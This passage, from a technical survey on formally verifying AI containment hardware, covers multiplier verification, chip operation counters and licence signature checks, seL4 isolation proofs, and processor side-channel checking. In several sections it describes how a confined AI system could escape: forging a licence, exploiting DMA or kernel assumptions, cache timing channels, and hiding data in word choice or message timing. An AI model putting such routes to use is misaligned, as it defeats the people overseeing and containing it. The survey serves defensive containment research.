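This remainder is nonzero only when all four input bits are 1, so the faulty circuit gives a wrong answer only for 3 × 3. It also gives the size of the error. The circuit outputs 13 instead of 9, which is 4 too high.

### Ideals, and why the order of the variables matters

Let g1, …, gr be the polynomials for the gates, such as c − xy, together with x² − x for each input. If they are all zero, so is any sum of the form

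*h1g1 + … + hrgr*

whatever polynomials the h's are. The set of all such sums is the ideal that g1, …, gr generate. A specification that belongs to the ideal must therefore hold for the circuit. For these circuits the converse is also true, so a correct circuit's specification always belongs. Deciding whether it does is the ideal membership problem.

The natural test is to divide the specification by the gate polynomials and see whether the remainder is zero. Division requires a "leading term" for each polynomial, and each step cancels a multiple of one of these terms. With several divisors, the remainder can be nonzero even when the multiplier is correct.

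A half adder, the circuit that adds two bits x and y, shows how. Its carry c and sum s have the polynomials c − xy and s − x − y + 2xy. Twice the first plus the second is 2c + s − x − y, so this polynomial is in the ideal. But if xy is the leading term of both gate polynomials, the division can't start, because no term of 2c + s − x − y is a multiple of xy. The remainder is then the whole polynomial, and the test rejects a true statement.

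A Gröbner basis prevents this. It is a set of generators for which the remainder is always unique and is zero exactly when the polynomial belongs to the ideal. Buchberger's algorithm, from 1965, turns any set of generators into a Gröbner basis by adding the missing polynomials. In the worst case, though, the amount of computation grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and a 64-bit multiplier has tens of thousands of them.

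Circuits can avoid this problem if the variables are ranked from outputs to inputs. Each gate's output then ranks above its inputs and becomes the leading term of the gate's polynomial. In the half adder, the leading terms are c and s. No two gates drive the same wire, so the leading terms have no variable in common, and by a standard theorem the gate polynomials are already a Gröbner basis. Kaufmann and Berthomieu explain that division then amounts to substitution, as in the worked example. The ranking is possible only if the circuit has no loops, because an output that fed back into its own gate's input would have to rank above itself.

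### Where the polynomials explode

In the two-bit example the polynomial never grew. For 16-bit multipliers, Kaufmann and Berthomieu cite a study in which the intermediate polynomials reached more than a million terms.

One cause is the OR gate. Written as a polynomial, the OR of two signals has three terms and the OR of n signals has 2^n − 1, so a chain of OR gates combining twenty signals has 1,048,575. Fast adders contain such chains because they compute carries in advance instead of passing them from column to column.

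Another cause is products that are always zero but don't look it. A half adder's sum and carry are never both 1, so their product is zero. The program can see this only after it has replaced both signals:

*xy(x + y − 2xy) = x²y + xy² − 2x²y² = xy + xy − 2xy = 0*

Until then it keeps the product and multiplies it into other terms. Good programs look for half adders first so they can delete these products early.

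Optimisation makes the half adders harder to find. Synthesis programs merge and share gates to save space and time. This hides the boundaries between adders and creates more products of this kind. In *Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026), a new open-source tool verified all 310 multipliers in a 64-bit set in their original form, but only 277 after one standard optimisation script and 222 after another. AMulet, an older tool, verified 243, 23 and 7 respectively. Factories make chips from optimised circuits, so the results after optimisation are more relevant.

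Bit width is a poor guide to difficulty for the same reason. *Spectral Approach to Verifying Non-linear Arithmetic Circuits* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2019) reports verifying circuits of up to 1,024 bits with over 12 million gates. It also notes that earlier algebraic methods had verified 512-bit multipliers of standard design, but that the polynomials grew explosively when the multipliers were heavily optimised.

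### Combining SAT with algebra

A multiplier ends with an adder that sums the last two rows of the long multiplication. *SAT, Computer Algebra, Multipliers* (Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers, 2020) explains that algebra handles the more complex of these adders badly. *Verifying Large Multipliers by Combining SAT and Computer Algebra* (2019), by the same three researchers, had already presented a workaround. Their program replaces the complex adder with a simple one, a SAT solver proves that the two adders agree, and algebra checks the simplified multiplier. This worked very well on circuits with a recognizable final adder, but the program may not find the adder when optimisation has blurred its boundary. Li and colleagues report that AMulet, which grew out of this work, occasionally replaced the adder incorrectly, which corrupted the multiplier.

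Kaufmann and Berthomieu addressed the explosion itself by ranking terms by degree, so that products come first. The gate polynomials then no longer form a Gröbner basis, as with the half adder whose division got stuck. But completing the basis adds linear relations, which contain no products, such as 2c + s − x − y = 0. Kaufmann and Berthomieu proved that these linear relations are enough to decide whether a circuit is correct, provided each product in the specification has its own variable. Substituting one linear expression into another can't raise the degree, so the polynomials stay small.

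The remaining task is to find the relations. For a two-bit multiplier, the full basis has 52 polynomials, 13 of them linear, and the proof needs only seven. Computing a full basis is infeasible for large circuits, so the tool computes small ones for pieces of the circuit. On optimised versions of a simple multiplier, it took less than 2 seconds at 32 bits, about 12 at 64 bits and about 230 at 128 bits. It solved only 29 of 192 more varied 64-bit designs within its limits of five minutes and about 10 gigabytes of memory.

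Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026), in *Avoiding Big Integers*, find the relations by guessing and checking. Their tool, TalisMan2.0, generates many valid sets of signal values for a piece of the circuit and uses linear algebra to find an equation that fits them all. A SAT solver then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the tool adds it to the samples and guesses again. If the tool finds no useful relation, it goes back to ordinary substitution.

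TalisMan2.0 also avoids the huge coefficients in these polynomials, which reach 2^127 for a 64-bit multiplier, by computing modulo several small primes. The multiplier's error is always smaller than 2^128, so if it is divisible by different primes whose product is larger than 2^128, it must be zero.

The combination solved all 207 circuits in the test within five minutes each, and none of the five other tools solved them all. The tool solved 98 with linear relations alone and 79 with substitution alone. Run times for a selection of 64-bit designs ranged from about 2 to 88 seconds. But all 207 circuits were correct, so the test did not measure how well the tool detects faulty designs.

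### Certificates for algebra

Like SMT solvers, these tools make mistakes. Li and colleagues found that a rival tool, RevSCA-2.0, rejected some correct multipliers. Certificates guard against the more dangerous mistake of accepting a faulty multiplier.

Kaufmann and Hofstadler (2025), in *Recycling Algebraic Proof Certificates*, describe the format. The certificate begins with the gate polynomials. Each later line lists some earlier polynomials, what to multiply each one by, and the sum that results. For the half adder, one line would be enough:

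*2 · (c − xy) + 1 · (s − x − y + 2xy) = 2c + s − x − y*

A checker called Pacheck 2.0 redoes each calculation, compares the result, and confirms that the specification appears among the derived polynomials. These checks don't require any Gröbner basis theory.

The certificate files for eight multipliers ranged from 454 megabytes to about 1.8 gigabytes, and checking took 10 to 57 seconds. Since the same small adders occur thousands of times in a multiplier, Kaufmann and Hofstadler let a certificate prove a pattern once and reuse it. In one case this cut the number of steps from 196,000 to 48,000, though the file shrank only from 454 to 439 megabytes.

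TalisMan2.0 does not yet produce certificates. AMulet does, but it solved few of the optimised designs. For a proof of containment, it may be worth using a less optimised multiplier, and accepting a larger and slower chip, to get a certificate from AMulet that others can check.

### Counting a chip's operations

A containment device might limit how much computing a chip does by counting its operations. An SMT solver can easily verify a circuit that adds one to a total. But an AI chip spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and it would be more practical to add the operations for a whole matrix multiplication at once. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes mkn multiplications of single numbers, so the counter would need multipliers to compute that product.

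Li and colleagues' tool accepts any combination of addition and multiplication. It verified a 256-bit adder in 15 milliseconds. It took 2.4 seconds to verify a circuit that multiplies a 63-bit number by a 65-bit one and adds a 128-bit number to the product.

The specification needs care here, for the same reason as the address check that wrapped around. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would fill a 64-bit counter in about 18,400 seconds, or roughly five hours, after which the total would start again from zero. A sound specification includes the carry out of the top bit:

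*new total + 2^64 · carry = old total + amount*

If the engineer checks only that the two sides are equal modulo 2^64, the algebra will prove the wrapping counter correct. Even proving the right equation doesn't show that the chip stops when the carry becomes 1, or that every operation reaches the counter.

### The arithmetic of a signature check

Another possible constraint is to make a chip run only with a licence from some authority. The licence would carry a digital signature, a number that the authority computes with a private key and the chip checks with the matching public key. One common kind of signature uses elliptic curves, and checking it consists largely of multiplications in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements.

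In the fields called GF(2^m), each element is a row of m bits, which stand for the coefficients of a polynomial in t. Addition is XOR, with no carries. Multiplication multiplies the polynomials and then reduces the result by a fixed rule. In GF(2²) the rule is t² = t + 1, so

*(a1t + a0)(b1t + b0) = (a1b0 + a0b1 + a1b1)t + (a0b0 + a1b1)*

with all sums modulo 2. If both inputs are 11 in binary, the answer is 10. As ordinary numbers, 3 × 3 has become 2.

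The algebra is easier for Galois field multipliers than for ordinary ones. Modulo 2, the term 2ab is zero, so XOR becomes a + b, and without carries a program can check each output bit separately. Lv, Kalla and Enescu applied Gröbner bases to large circuits of this kind in 2013. In *Efficient Parallel Verification of Galois Field Multipliers* (2016), Yu and Ciesielski checked the output bits in parallel on multipliers of up to 571 bits. They included optimised versions, which the earlier work had left out.

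That is large enough for real cryptography. However, most elliptic-curve signatures in use today work modulo a large prime, which brings back carries. A zero remainder isn't sufficient there, because the circuit's output must also be smaller than the modulus. *Formal Verification of Modular Multipliers* explains this for two simpler families of moduli. Modulo 7, for example, the three-bit outputs 000 and 111 both represent zero, but a circuit that compared them bit by bit would treat them as different and might refuse a valid licence.

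### Comparisons, loops and single bits

A correct multiplier is only one component of such a lock. Somebody must also prove three things to which algebra is poorly suited: that the chip compares the right values, that it starts only when they match, and that no sequence of resets or interrupts leads to the running state by another path.

For example, the polynomial a − ab equals 1 if bit a is greater than bit b and 0 otherwise. It has two terms, and each bit added to the numbers being compared multiplies the number of terms by four and adds two. A comparison of two 64-bit numbers therefore has about 2 × 10^38 terms when written out in its input bits, but an SMT solver handles it easily. The memory rule in the first section consists of two such comparisons.

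Checking whether a chip can ever reach a forbidden state also involves many steps. Registers feed their contents back into the circuit, creating loops that the ranking from outputs to inputs doesn't allow. Engineers can avoid the loops by copying the circuit once per clock tick, as in bounded model checking, but then the program must substitute through every copy. According to Beame and Liew, in the non-arithmetic parts of a circuit, Gröbner methods can only handle problems several orders of magnitude smaller than those a SAT solver can.

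An equation that algebra proves easily can still be hard to use, because a lock may depend on one bit of a result while the equation concerns the whole number. Liew cites a proof that deriving facts about single bits from such an equation can take exponentially many terms in the proof system behind Gröbner methods. The practical approach is to prove the multipliers with algebra and use SAT and SMT solvers for the rest of the lock.

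### The assumption that nobody can forge a signature

Suppose engineers prove all of it, so that the chip runs only when the signature equation holds. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the AI system could still emit a valid signature for any licence, since a signature is just a string of a few hundred bits, and the circuit would correctly accept it. The claim that an AI system cannot unlock the chip is therefore false under that assumption. Proving the claim requires an assumption about what the AI system can find.

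Elliptic-curve signatures rely on the assumption that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, or forge a signature in some other way. Nobody has proved this. A proof that no efficient method exists would also show that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, which would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A large enough quantum computer could recover the private key with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

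The main evidence for the assumption is that many capable people have tried for decades to find an efficient method for ordinary computers and failed. Their failure is good evidence about human attackers, but weaker evidence about an AI system much better at mathematics. Being smarter didn't improve a system's chances against the repaired instruction gate, but it might well do so here. If the AI system found such a method, it could sign its own licence even though every theorem about the chip's arithmetic would still be true.

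## The seL4 kernel: a proof of isolation and its assumptions

Memory protection enforces whatever limits the most privileged software puts in the registers. On most computers that software is the operating system's kernel, which has full access to the machine and decides which program may use which memory. A fault in the kernel can therefore let a program reach memory it should not, even if the circuit that checks each access works correctly.

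seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the work that needs full privilege, such as assigning memory, scheduling programs and passing messages between them. File systems, network code and device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the typical size of a conventional kernel at a thousand times that of a microkernel. seL4's small size made a full proof possible, though still very expensive. The team completed the first one on 29 July 2009, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* calls seL4 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of its actual code.

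### From security properties to machine code

The proofs form a chain. At the top of the chain, the team proved security properties of an abstract specification of the kernel. A second proof connects that specification to the C code, and for some processors a third connects the C code to the machine code. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported the first confidentiality proof for the C code in *seL4*. The kernel then had 8,830 lines of C, and the specification had 4,970 lines. The team wrote the specification in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step.

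The connection between the specification and the C code is called refinement. It means that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. For every starting state s and every sequence of events e,

*outcomes(C code, s, e) ⊆ outcomes(specification, s, e)*

This proof took about 25 person-years. Much of that time went into finding and proving invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation. The security proofs could then use the much simpler specification. Murray and colleagues estimate that this reduced their effort about tenfold.

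Refinement doesn't automatically preserve secrecy, though. If a specification allows a system call to return either 0 or 1, C code that returns a bit of another program's password would satisfy it. The researchers therefore had to remove every such choice that a program could observe, and they found several places where the kernel made these choices using data that the specification left out. Making the specification more exact took 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The confidentiality proof took 26 more and came to 27,756 lines, about three times the length of the kernel.

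Automatic tools check the last link by comparing the machine code with the C code. They include Z3, the solver that checked Rocket Chip's memory protection. Where this link exists, the proof doesn't assume that the compiler is correct.

The proofs apply only to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its later announcement that the 64-bit Arm confidentiality proof was complete.

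| Processor | C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved | announced, not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The RISC-V entry for machine code is uncertain. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) mentions an earlier proof of this link, but the seL4 Foundation's list does not include it. The row for x86, the type of processor in most servers, is the weakest. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* also gives multicore operation as an example of an unverified configuration.

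### Integrity and confidentiality

A program on seL4 can use memory or any other resource only through a capability, which is a reference to the resource combined with a set of rights, such as reading or writing. The kernel stores capabilities where programs can't alter them, so a program can't make one up as it could an address.

An initial program isolates other programs by dividing the system into partitions, each with its own memory and capabilities, and then deletes itself. A policy specifies what authority each partition has over the others. Integrity means that whenever the system moves from one state to the next, the running partition had authority for every change. If partition 2 may only read from partition 1, for example, nothing in partition 1 changes while partition 2 runs. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that no step gives a partition more authority than the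 policy allows, so the guarantee covers runs of any length. Integrity is a safety property, much like the write rule in the first section.

Confidentiality limits what a partition can learn, and it is harder to state. It is a form of noninterference, the requirement that what one party does or holds makes no difference to what another can observe. The definition has to compare two runs, because no single run can show a violation. If a program reads a 0, that run doesn't show whether it would have read a 1 had another party's secret been different. Confidentiality is therefore not a safety property, and a circuit watching one run could not identify the step at which confidentiality failed.

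Murray and colleagues write s ~p t when states s and t look the same to partition p. This covers everything p can read directly and everything the kernel would reveal to it in answer to a system call. In the simplest case, where no other partition may send information to p, their theorem is:

*For any reachable states s and t and any number n, if s ~p t and the scheduler's data are the same in both, then s′ ~p t′, where s′ and t′ are any states that n steps lead to from s and t.*

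States s and t can differ in everything else, including every other partition's secrets. Since p's view is the same either way, none of those secrets can reach p. If some partitions may send information to p, directly or through others, the two states must also look the same to those partitions at the start. The full theorem specifies these partitions for each n. They depend on the order in which partitions run, because a policy may let A send information to B and B to C without letting A send it to C directly.

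The proof considers only one step at a time:

*If s ~p t, the scheduler's data agree, and s and t also look the same to the running partition whenever it may send to p, then the two states still look the same to p after one step.*

This is called an unwinding condition, and it is equivalent to the full theorem. The argument resembles the invariance argument for the instruction gate, except that it tracks two states instead of one. The two states start out indistinguishable to p, and no step can change that.

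### Two programs and a shared variable

Suppose program A has a secret bit a, program B has a bit b, and both can read a shared bit x. B may send information to A, but A may not send any to B. They take turns on a fixed schedule. B uses its turn to copy b into x, and A uses its turn to replace a with the exclusive or of a and x.

B can see b and x. Take any two states in which b and x have the same values and it is the same program's turn, while a may differ.

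- *B's turn.* In both states x becomes b. Since b was the same in both, so is x, and the states still look the same to B.
- *A's turn.* Only a changes, and B can't see it, so the states still look the same to B.

B therefore never learns anything about a, however long the programs run.

Now suppose A also sets x to 0 whenever a is 1. Consider two states in which b and x are both 1, but a is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. After A's turn, x is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so B can read the secret from x. This pair of states is a counterexample to the unwinding condition.

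The proof for seL4 has the same two cases. When the running partition may not send to p, the result follows from integrity, because the partition can't change anything p sees and so can't create a difference. The case where it may send to p took most of the work, because the kernel reads data on the partition's behalf and could reveal too much. For example, when a program sends a message without waiting for a reply, the kernel checks whether a receiver is waiting. The researchers had to show that the sender sees the same result for every possible state of the message queue.

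They also found a channel that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. If two partitions hold capabilities to the same object and one deletes its own, the kernel deletes the object only if the other partition has already done the same. The object then works like x in the faulty example. They fixed this by placing a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can reach it, so that the last one never disappears.

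### What a program could gain if an assumption failed

A program in a partition can't make the theorem false, so an escape would have to exploit one of the theorem's assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a fairly short list of them.

The first assumption is that the hardware works as the design model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it stays within its operating conditions. If the processor allowed an access that its manual forbids, a program could read another partition's memory or overwrite the kernel. Physical faults could have the same effect. A processor could also have features that the design model leaves out. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. The proof might still succeed, but one partition could leave a message in those registers for the next.

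The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and puts it in the starting state that the proofs assume. An AI program in a partition can't attack this code while it runs, because the partitions don't exist yet, but the program could benefit later from a mistake in it. For instance, if the boot code handed out a page of kernel memory as free memory, a program that received the page could rewrite the kernel's data. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but no current verified configuration covers the code as it is now.

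The kernel also contains assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel. An error in leaving the kernel could let a program keep running with the kernel's privileges, which would give it control of everything. A smaller error could mix up the register contents of two programs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports an error of this second kind in the code that switches between programs on Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which lets seL4 run whole operating systems as guests. With the right timing, one guest could overwrite another's value in the PAR_EL1 register. The error affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that switching works.

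The proof also assumes that caches are managed correctly. As on Rocket Chip, an old entry in the address cache could let a program keep using a page that now belongs to another partition. The known fault in this area, present in every version before 16.0.0, was less useful to an attacker but still serious. On some 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones, a program with enough authority over its own memory could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped.

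The Foundation claims that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, and the crash is consistent with this because it came from a part that the proof assumes is correct. A crash could still help an AI system if the software monitoring the system ran on the same machine. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in that release.

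The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) is the most problematic for AI. Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor, so the kernel's memory protection doesn't apply to these accesses. A program that controls a disk controller, for example, may be able to make it overwrite the kernel with data from the disk. Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the kernel's verifiers, wrote on the project's mailing list that "seL4 does not enforce absence of DMA." He said users must either keep such devices away from untrusted programs or trust the drivers and the devices.

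A circuit called an IOMMU can check each device's memory accesses, and Klein considered the problem solved on machines that have one. But no verified configuration covers the IOMMU, so the code that manages it would have to be trusted without proof. Large AI models run on graphics processors and similar accelerators, which need DMA to fetch their data. Anyone using seL4 to confine such a model would have to leave out the accelerator or rely on something the proofs don't cover.

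Finally, the proof assumes that the system is configured correctly. The initial distribution of capabilities must match the policy, and only the timer may interrupt a program, because the kernel does not keep one partition's interrupts from another. If the initial program mistakenly left one partition with a capability to a thread in another, the first could overwrite the second's registers and take it over, and a correct kernel would allow it. The team has also verified a program that sets up the capabilities from a written description, but the Foundation lists this verification only for the Sabre Lite configuration.

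### Why the proof leaves out timing

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the design model of the hardware includes every way information can travel. The Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." The model includes registers and memory but does not describe timing in detail. The Foundation explains that the proof remains valid, but that its conclusion holds only for channels visible in the model. This is normal for proofs about information flow, which the Foundation says "can never be absolute".

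The missing channels are easy to use. An AI program can send a bit to a cooperating program in another partition through a cache they share. It sends a 1 by reading enough of its own memory to push the other program's data out of the cache, and a 0 by doing nothing. The other program detects the bit by timing its own reads. Neither program reads or writes the other's memory, so the integrity and confidentiality theorems still hold. At 100 bits a second, this channel would carry about a megabyte a day. The Spectre attacks on processors use a channel of this kind to get stolen data out.

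A program can also make a system call just before its turn ends. The kernel can't switch partitions until it finishes the call or reaches a point where it checks for interrupts, so the next program starts late and can notice the delay. Murray and colleagues knew of this channel in 2013 but left it open because the remedies reduce performance, and how much of a reduction is acceptable depends on what the system is for.

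### Time protection

The seL4 researchers have since developed a set of defences called time protection, which Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* traces to a 2018 paper. The larger caches outside the processor core are big enough to divide, so each partition gets its own section. The caches and other stores inside the core are too small to divide, so the kernel flushes them, or resets them to a fixed state, at every switch between partitions. In the shared-variable example, this is like clearing x every time A's turn ends.

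The time a flush takes can depend on what the last program left behind, so the kernel also waits until a fixed moment, late enough for the slowest possible flush, before it starts the next program. It blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions as well. Otherwise a program could start a disk operation that finishes during another program's turn, and that program would detect the interruption.

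*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, by Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023), defines what time protection has to guarantee. The definition treats the clock and the state of the caches as visible to the running partition. The paper does not model any real cache in detail. For the stores that the kernel flushes, it assumes the worst case, in which every address a program uses might leave a trace. It proves that a generic operating system meets the definition if it flushes, partitions and waits, but the proof does not cover seL4 itself.

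The proof of time protection for seL4 is unfinished. The existing refinement proof shows that the C code gives the right results, but timing also depends on which memory addresses the code touches as it runs, since each one can change a cache. In *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, Liang asks how to prove that the C code stays within a partition's addresses when this is known only for an intermediate version of the kernel written in Haskell.

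The team first tried to record every address the kernel touched as it ran. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, reports that this change still broke the existing proofs in more than 685 places after the first repairs, and that the team abandoned the approach. The team now aims to prove that the kernel's references never lead outside a fixed set of addresses. As of September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was in progress, and the proof for the C code was still to come.

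Most hardware isn't ready either. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison) describes earlier tests on x86 and two Arm platforms, all of which lacked an instruction to flush many of the stores inside the core. Some of those stores could not be switched off, so certain channels were impossible to close. On x86, the kernel couldn't flush the innermost cache without flushing all the others, which is very slow. No platform had a built-in way to wait until a fixed time, though waiting in software worked well in tests.

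An open-source RISC-V platform called Cheshire does have the necessary operations. Its `fence.t` instruction flushes everything inside the core and then waits until a set time, and the kernel can divide Cheshire's outer cache into sections of different sizes and flush them separately. However, Cheshire is a research platform, very different from the machines that run large AI models.

Even one-way communication needs special hardware. An operator might send data to a confined AI system through shared memory that the system can read but not write. The system's reads change what is in the cache, and the sender can detect these changes by timing its own accesses, so the system can use its reads to send messages back. Sison describes tests in which the kernel copied the data to a separate area instead, which removed the channel but added 19 to 34 percent overhead for each page of memory. A method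 with less overhead, which tried to flush the cache by filling it with other data, still leaked for larger transfers.

### An AI system inside a partition

Murray and colleagues assume that all programs outside the kernel are malicious, work together, and know the whole system's code and configuration. The programs may run any instructions and try any system call. The theorem therefore covers an AI system of any ability, like the instruction gate's proof and unlike the licence check.

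An isolated AI system would be of little use, so an operator would probably let it communicate through a filter. The AI system, the filter and the network software would each run in a separate partition, and the policy would allow information to flow only from the AI system to the filter and from the filter to the network. The theorem would show that, over the channels in the design model, nothing from the AI system reaches the network except through the filter.

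Somebody would still have to show that the filter works. A proof about the filter would rely on what the kernel's system calls do, and Sison points out that nobody has yet proved that the kernel's specification matches its manual. His group has nearly finished such proofs for a few cases, including one in which a program waits for a signal from another.

Like the write rule, the theorem doesn't cover content, so it would still hold if the filter let a fraudulent email through. An AI system could also hide data in its choice of words or in the timing of its messages. A filter that checked every word but forwarded each message immediately would pass that timing on to the network.

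## Processors checked for leaks between programs

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes. The manual defines the instruction set, meaning the instructions a program can use and what each one does to registers and memory. It does not specify how the processor carries out each instruction or how long that takes. Those design choices make up the microarchitecture.

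Designers use this freedom to make processors fast. A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor's core. Branch prediction guesses which path a program will take at a branch, and speculation runs the instructions on that path before the processor has checked the guess. An out-of-order processor also starts later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. If a guess was wrong, or an earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden, the processor discards the results. Registers and memory then look as if the extra instructions had never run.

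### How a correct processor can leak

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that use these discarded instructions to steal data. The instructions leave traces in the cache and elsewhere that change how long later instructions take. In Meltdown, the trace comes from the attacking program's own forbidden read, while in Spectre it comes from the processor's wrong guess about a program that is allowed to read the secret.

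A processor can leak in both ways and still meet its instruction-set specification. It blocks every forbidden read and leaves the right contents in its registers and memory, but the specification does not require a program's timing to be independent of data the program may not read. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity microarchitectures as root of trust* also concludes that a design without bugs may still leak through its timing. A proof that a processor follows its instruction-set specification would therefore miss these leaks.

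Closing leaks one at a time has not worked well. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Foreshadow, an attack that read other programs' data from Intel's innermost cache. Intel responded by emptying that cache whenever the processor switched programs, but other researchers soon found similar leaks from small buffers beside it. A simplified description of the processor could easily have left out those buffers, so Tan and colleagues argue for checking the register-transfer description, which includes them.

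Manufacturers have published few proofs that their processors prevent leaks between programs. According to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), Arm appeared to be the only major manufacturer that had formally proved some of its processors safe from Meltdown. Spectre was harder to prevent, and the protections in products on sale were weak.

### Two copies of one processor

The confidentiality proof for seL4 compares two runs, because noninterference can't be seen in a single run. Hardware engineers make the same comparison by building a model that contains two copies of the processor. Fadiheh and colleagues did this in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, and their method is known as UPEC.

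The two copies hold the same data everywhere except in one protected memory location, which contains the secret. The solver then looks for a violation of this property:

*If both copies start in the same state and memory protection covers the secret, their program-visible registers are the same at every later clock tick.*

Comparing the copies at every tick catches differences in timing as well as wrong values. If one copy waits a tick longer, its registers will differ from the other's during that tick. The program is also an unknown in the formula, so the solver covers every possible program, as the arbitrary-output assumption requires, and nobody has to suggest how the secret might escape.

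A run from the moment the processor starts would be far too long for the solver to check, so UPEC begins in an arbitrary state, as induction does. Starting this way usually causes false alarms about states the processor never reaches, but comparing two copies of the processor largely prevents them. When both copies start in the same unreachable state, they normally go wrong in the same way, so the solver finds no difference.

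Some false alarms still involve the secret, so Fadiheh and colleagues excluded them by also assuming that no access to the secret is under way at the start, that the cache follows its communication protocol, and that the operating system never passes the secret to an ordinary program. A proof like seL4's could support the last assumption. They also left the cache's stored data out of the formula and required only that both copies read the same value from every location except the secret one.

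The solver often finds that the secret has reached an internal buffer that programs can't see. This is a warning of a possible leak, and an engineer then has to either prove that the secret always stops there or find a way for it to get further.

The researchers tried UPEC on Rocket Chip, the processor whose memory protection appears in the first section. When the secret was only in main memory, the solver took 35 minutes to prove that the secret never entered the processor, and an engineer spent about five hours on the work. When the cache also held a copy, the search took three hours and produced 20 warnings. Proving that none of them led to a leak took ten person-days.

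The researchers then deliberately made two leaky versions of Rocket Chip, both of which passed all the tests in the standard RISC-V test framework. One differed from the original in only 17 of about 250,000 lines, and the change made the processor slightly faster, so a designer could have made it in good faith. UPEC gave a warning for each version within about a minute and found a complete leak in 3 minutes for one and 18 for the other. Rocket Chip runs instructions in order, so avoiding out-of-order processors isn't enough to avoid leaks like Meltdown.

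### Contracts about what a processor may reveal

UPEC protects data that a program may not read. Encryption software has a different problem, because it must read a secret key and could reveal the key through its own timing. Its programmers need to know which operations take the same time whatever the data. A leakage contract tells them by listing what the processor may reveal as it runs each instruction. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two runs,

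*whenever the listed information is the same in both, an attacker's observations are the same in both.*

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny one-register processor. Its three instructions add a number to the register, multiply the register by a number, and set the register to zero. Multiplication takes longer for some values than for others, and takes one tick if either number is 0 or 1.

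If the register holds a secret when a program multiplies, an attacker can learn something about the secret by timing the multiplication. Setting the register to zero first prevents this. The contract for this processor therefore lists the register's value at each multiplication and whether the other number is 0 or 1. A programmer who keeps secrets out of the listed items is safe, provided the processor satisfies the contract.

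Wang and colleagues built a tool called LeaVe to prove this for register-transfer designs. Like UPEC, it compares two copies of the processor. Its proofs, like other induction proofs, need additional facts about the design, many of which LeaVe finds itself. It starts by guessing that each register and wire has the same value in both copies. An SMT solver looks for counterexamples, and LeaVe drops each guess that fails until the remaining ones pass the induction step. If those are enough to show that the timing is the same in both copies, the proof is complete.

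LeaVe also assumes that the processor computes the right results, which engineers normally check separately. For Sodor, a small teaching processor, this assumption cut the proof time from 33.5 hours to less than two.

The contracts differed a good deal between processors. For DarkRISCV, a simple open-source design, LeaVe proved in 7 to 11 minutes that timing reveals only which instructions the program runs. Sodor's timing also reveals whether the condition of each branch is true. In the counterexample that showed this, a branch led to the next instruction whether or not its condition held, but the number of ticks differed.

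Checking Ibex, a production-quality processor, took about 25 hours. Its contract also lists whether a divisor is zero, because division then takes 1 tick instead of 37, and whether memory addresses fall on word boundaries. Wang and colleagues assumed that no interrupts or exceptions occur, so their proof can't rule out a leak like Meltdown, which involves an exception. They also assumed that the program uses no privileged instructions and that an attacker sees only when each instruction finishes.

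A later tool, LeaSyn, both writes the contract and proves it. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) reports that LeaSyn did this for six processors from three families, taking less than 48 hours for each. The contracts were considerably more precise than earlier ones, so programmers had fewer unnecessary restrictions to follow.

These contracts are a problem for containment because they rely on a cooperative programmer. An AI program trying to send a message to another program would do the opposite of the contract's guidance, for example by choosing its branches to encode the message. UPEC can show that a program never learns a secret it isn't allowed to read, but it also doesn't stop a program from using the cache to pass on data it already has. Preventing that would take something like the time protection planned for seL4. A contract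 would still help the people building that protection, because it gives them a complete list of what can affect the timing visible to the attacker it assumes.

### How large a processor the solvers can handle

Most fast processors run instructions out of order, which makes proofs much harder. The usual test case is BOOM, an open-source RISC-V design. *An Exhaustive Approach to Detecting Transient Execution Side Channels in RTL Designs* (2021) extended UPEC to BOOM and found two new attack scenarios.

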